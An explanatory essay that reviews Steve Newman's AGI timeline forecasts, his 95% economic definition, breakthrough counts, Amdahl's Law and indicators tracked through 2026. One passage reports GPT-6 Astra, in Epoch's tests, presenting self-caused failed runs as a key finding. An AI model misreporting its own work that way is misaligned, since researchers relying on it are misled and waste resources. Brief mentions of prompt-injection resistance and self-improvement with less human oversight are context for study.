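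### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Newman's claim also depends on self-improvement becoming a major force only slightly before AGI. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the most advanced models were starting to automate research. Anthropic said that Claude was already helping to develop stronger models and might soon do almost all of the research and engineering behind them. But the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

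People were still essential to the process. According to Axios, they were choosing research goals, checking results and overseeing the computers that train the models. Epoch's tests suggest why. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Hong and colleagues, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A laboratory that relied on such research without checking it could waste a lot of computing power. Even help that saves time may not speed up progress. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, as Restrepo assumes, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its present pace.

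If people do leave the loop, the pace will depend partly on how long each cycle takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies this "generation time" mathematically. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes six months, capability quadruples each year, which is fast but steady. If the first takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a single year. Such runaway growth requires the generation time to fall rapidly toward zero, which training runs and chip factories make difficult. This supports Newman's view a little, because a slower loop gives the rest of the economy more time to keep up, but growth can still be faster than exponential without running away.

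Self-improvement might also produce progress that is too narrow for his argument. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence across all fields. If so, a laboratory could have AI that is superb at coding and AI research and still wait years for AI that can run a hospital. Hypergrowth would be delayed too, but a devastating cyberattack might not be, because it draws heavily on the coding skills that such a laboratory would improve first.

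## How the definition shapes Newman's forecasts

Forecasters define AGI so differently that a reader can learn little from a predicted date unless the forecaster explains what is supposed to happen by then. Anthropic expects "powerful AI", defined partly as AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knows of. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the group's forecasters moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly further.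 In January 2025, Newman gave the end of 2028 as his earliest plausible date for AGI.

All these dates fall within about two years, yet someone could accept the first two and still think that Newman's AGI was decades away. An AI system that does Nobel-level physics in a data center can't mend a roof, and a company that no longer needs programmers may still need its other workers. Claims about AGI are even harder to check when they come with no definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the new GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

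### A slow path and a fast one

Newman makes his forecast in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which he reposted on the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He describes the slowest path to AGI he can make a good argument for, assuming no catastrophes or deliberate pauses, and the fastest he can describe "with a straight face".

On the slow path, making models bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, because good training data runs short and the cost becomes hard to justify. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep improving, but only on encapsulated tasks, which come with all their inputs and have answers that are easy to check. Problems that take a person more than a few hours stay difficult. AI agents, which pursue a goal for long periods with little supervision, perform so poorly that pundits are still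 announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. In the laboratories, AI makes researchers about twice as fast but doesn't supply the new ideas they need. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some large companies and job markets, but the world works much as it did before.

On the fast path, machines generate the training data, so computing power can make up for shortages of data and talent. AI takes over most of the work of running experiments and later most of the innovation. An "awkward intermediate period" comes in between, when AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still poor at, say, setting a research agenda. Laboratories get through it by running huge numbers of experiments and stumbling on discoveries. One discovery probably lets AI keep and revise its own notes. Another lets it learn continuously,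 so that it gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. AI also has to become capable of messy work that can't be separated from its surroundings. Newman admits he has no clear idea how this could happen so quickly, but he thinks the fast path depends on it.

Even then, he has a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 unless more or less all of the following happen:

1. Several major, unexpected advances arrive within about two years, each at least as important as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. They probably also have to address the main gaps, such as continuous learning, messy real-world tasks and long-term planning.
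2. Threshold effects appear, so that small improvements in training produce large gains in planning, resistance to trickery and other key abilities.
3. Algorithms keep getting more efficient extremely quickly, so that companies can deploy advanced AI on a massive scale even though chip production can grow only so fast.

Much of this list follows from the 95% definition. Someone who defined AGI by exam results could leave out the messy tasks. The third condition would hardly matter under a definition with no cost requirement, since one capable machine in a laboratory would be enough. Replacing workers cost-effectively across an economy takes many machines, which will be expensive to run while chips are scarce.

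### Counting breakthroughs

Newman bases his date for AGI on a count of breakthroughs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and he expected its reasoning model o3 in January 2025, 22 months later. He counts one major breakthrough between them, the use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason in long chains of steps. He thinks AGI will require several more, and so will take at least twice as long as the step from GPT-4 to o3. Counting from January 2025, doubling the 22 months gives September 2028 as the earliest date, and doubling his rounded figure of two years gives January 2029.

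That is the shortest time he thinks it could take. He also says that AGI within three or four years would need at least one breakthrough a year, or three or four in all. At the earlier pace of one every 22 months, the third would arrive in July 2030 and the fourth in May 2032, so his fast path requires breakthroughs almost twice as often as before. A less demanding definition of AGI would require fewer breakthroughs. Someone who asked only for expert answers to self-contained questions might think the reasoning models were the last breakthrough needed.

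One breakthrough in 22 months is very little evidence for a rate. Newman lists reasons for progress to speed up (bigger budgets, help from AI) and to slow down (exhausted data, more complicated systems), but he doesn't estimate which will have the larger effect. He also concedes that some "breakthroughs" may be ordinary improvements that happen to cross a threshold, which nobody could count in advance. The count may also leave out time spent waiting for feedback from real-world use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that wait to limit the pace of progress, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

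A reader of the LessWrong version raised the opposite objection, giving a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make OpenAI's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The reader thought that scaling up existing methods could achieve this without a breakthrough. Another reader replied that computing power and the judgment of senior researchers would limit the gain to perhaps a factor of two.

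### Speeding up half of a job

Newman's reason for expecting limited gains from AI tools is Amdahl's Law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction p of a job, and does that part s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In his example, AI makes someone ten times as productive at half of the job. Ten hours of work then take 5.5 hours, five for the unchanged half and half an hour for the rest, so the job goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its half a thousand times as fast, that half would take 18 seconds, but the job would still take slightly more than five hours, so speeding up that half alone can never make the job go twice as fast.

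A company with 100 such workers could do the same work with 55, but it would still need those 55, and better AI for the same half of the job would barely reduce the number. If AI could do the whole job, the company could run as many copies as it could pay for. This is why Newman treats AI that helps with tasks so differently from AI that replaces workers, and why high scores on encapsulated tasks don't persuade him that AGI is near.

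The two readers partly disagreed about p. If engineering is 80% of the human work in a laboratory, and AI does it ten times as fast, the researchers' work as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the work as a whole would go only five times as fast. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over much of the judgment as well.

### The indicators and the record

Newman wanted signs that would show which path the world was on. The most important is how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories could see it. He also listed signs the public could watch, and said the fast path should bring major progress on many of them in 2025 and more or less all of them in 2026.

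| Indicator | What would point to the fast path | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Large, lasting gains that spread beyond mathematics, science and coding | Partly met |
| Agents | Wide use in open settings, for hours at a time | Met in software, partly met elsewhere |
| Long tasks | People find long AI jobs worth the wait and the cost | Met for software that is easy to check, otherwise unclear |
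| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Partly met |
| Adoption | AI adapts itself to a workplace as a new hire would | Partly met |
| Larger models | A broad leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, preferably by the end of 2025 | Probably met, but late |
| Capital spending | Spending on data centers keeps multiplying | Met |
| New techniques | At least one a year as important as reasoning, especially continuous learning | Unclear |

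Reasoning has improved most where answers are easy to check. Newman said "unambiguously superhuman" scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, would support a short timeline. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Newman defined a superhuman score as one higher than elite specialists would average if each question went to a specialist in its exact field, so 74.2% may or may not be enough.

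Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Newman had quoted Jack Morris's remark that, strangely, AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the hypothesis. Whether AI can reliably plan the trip is harder to judge, because a computer can check a proof but only the traveler can judge the trip. In Epoch's tests, AI still fell short of the standard for employees on work that can't be checked in this way.

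Agents have done much better than they would have on the slow path. In *Hyperproductivity* (2025), Newman described software teams that reportedly used agents to "enter takeoff", with productivity rising every week. In a spring 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, he said software companies were telling him that one person now did what used to take a team.

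Progress on some long tasks has been even faster. In August 2025, Newman cited a trend in which the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months and had reached around two hours. At that rate, it would reach roughly ten hours by December 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* instead forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but only if the tasks are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

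Newman's use of AI shows why robustness is only partly met. He has built about 15 personal tools with AI, including one that reads his incoming messages and shows him the urgent ones, but he doesn't let AI answer his email, partly for security reasons. He told The Cognitive Revolution that each new model seems to resist malicious hidden instructions better than the last, and that he had heard of surprisingly few disasters. But he said everyone agrees that such systems are fundamentally insecure.

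OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so AI has spread beyond early adopters. Newman's indicator also requires the adaptability he expects of any AI that replaces a worker. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes how this adaptability could speed adoption. A company wouldn't need to hire specialists to install AGI, because the AI could do the integration and even plan the staff's training. Regulation could still hold adoption back for years. Newman wouldn't count a delay caused by regulation as evidence against the fast path, but if inertia caused it, he would suspect that the AI was still inflexible.

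The capital spending is easy to assess. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plans for 2026 that Fortune reported that October total as much as $740 billion. Larger models had not produced the broad leap by August 2025, when Newman found GPT-5 uneventful. But in November 2026, METR calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting unseen code about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

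The evidence on new techniques is much weaker. AI now works for many hours at a time, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that took a fundamentally new method or many small improvements. It is also unclear whether any laboratory has solved continuous learning, which Newman thought would probably be necessary for AGI to arrive within a few years.

By the end of 2026, AI was ahead of the slow path in several respects, especially on agents and long tasks. That doesn't mean AGI is on track for 2028. AI that is superhuman at self-contained problems but unreliable at much else fits the fast path's "awkward intermediate period" quite well, and Newman never said how long that period would last. The Riemann proof is weak evidence about its length, since he expected astonishing mathematics before AGI.

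### "But I don't know why"

Newman opens *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, on Second Thoughts, by admitting that he couldn't say what the AI of August 2025 lacked. He suspects that one gap is sample-efficient learning, the ability to learn from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and still couldn't handle snow. (A reader objected that the teenager has had about fifteen years of preparation.) Another gap may be continuous learning. Models stop learning once they are released, so Newman says they do everything "in their first hour on the job".

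Both problems may get worse as tasks get longer. A model that practices a task and learns only whether it succeeded gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt. That is tolerable for a task of a few minutes, but a model practicing month-long projects would learn roughly one bit a month. Dividing the project into short tasks helps less than it seems to, because an agent that forgets everything after each task doesn't build up an understanding of the whole project as a programmer does.

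Newman can deny that a system is AGI on the grounds that it can't take over people's work, whereas someone who defines AGI by a list of abilities has to name one the system lacks. In August 2025 AI was cheap and employers had good reason to use it, yet they still needed people for most jobs. Slow adoption might explain this at a hospital or a bank, but it explains it poorly at the AI laboratories, which have few barriers to using their own tools and still employed many engineers.

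His judgment could therefore hold even if his examples no longer did. In 2025 he cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence that models were poor at learning new ideas from a few examples, and noted that they still struggled with the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that version in 2026 with the standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Newman had also suspected that AI might solve open problems in mathematics without providing any insight. But when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof used a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*. Neither result made AI able to do 95% of economic activity.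 Still, a critic could fairly object that the claim "something is missing" is hard to disprove until jobs begin to disappear.

The more serious objection is that an impact definition gives little warning before AI reaches the threshold. Amdahl's Law shows why. If AI did its part of a job instantly, automating the first 50% would double a worker's output, and going from 90% to 95% would also double it. Someone watching only productivity figures would see modest gains until near the end, then enormous ones. Newman expects something similar in the workplace. As long as people have to coordinate the work, it matters little that AI can run all night or copy itself. Once AI does most of the higher-level work, a manager might have the equivalent of two weeks of progress to catch up on each morning. He thinks AI could go from tool to main participant fairly quickly, like a phase change in physics.

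Newman's indicators partly make up for this weakness, because most of them measure what AI can do before it replaces anyone. So he relies on capability tests for warning even though he defines AGI by its impact.

### Newman's views in 2026

By the spring of 2026 Newman was less confident that AGI was far away. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the models were amazing and still far from AGI, but that it was getting harder to "maintain the courage of my convictions". Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was remarkably good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Newman gave it 300 points for this, on a scale where matching the full depth and range of human ability would earn about 50,000. He meant the numbers only as an illustration. He also worried that he might be "full of it", because he struggled to find good examples of what AI still couldn't do.

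He also said that the term AGI had become "so useless", and instead described something as good as the programmer Jeff Dean and the mathematician Terence Tao, and as good as people are at everything else. This is a capability definition, and in some ways a higher bar than his own 95% definition, since replacing most workers doesn't require matching the best person in every field. But the description was offhand and doesn't show that he had given up the 95% definition.

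His timeline is just as hard to compare. He thought AGI was still "quite a ways" off, but added that this "might only be like five years now", which would mean about 2031. The end of 2028 had been the earliest date he could easily imagine, while five years was a loose guess at how short "quite a ways" might be, so the later date doesn't mean he had become more pessimistic.

Newman left three questions open. He didn't know which skills besides coding, such as the judgment to design good training exercises, go into making better models. He didn't know whether AI that was superhuman at coding and mathematics would soon be as good at marketing, teaching or managing a team. He was also less sure than before that capable robots would follow soon. He pointed out that a car has about as many degrees of freedom as one finger, and self-driving still took decades. Superintelligence might solve the remaining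 problems quickly, or robots might need another 30 years, in which case an Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 and AGI, in Newman's sense, in the 2050s.
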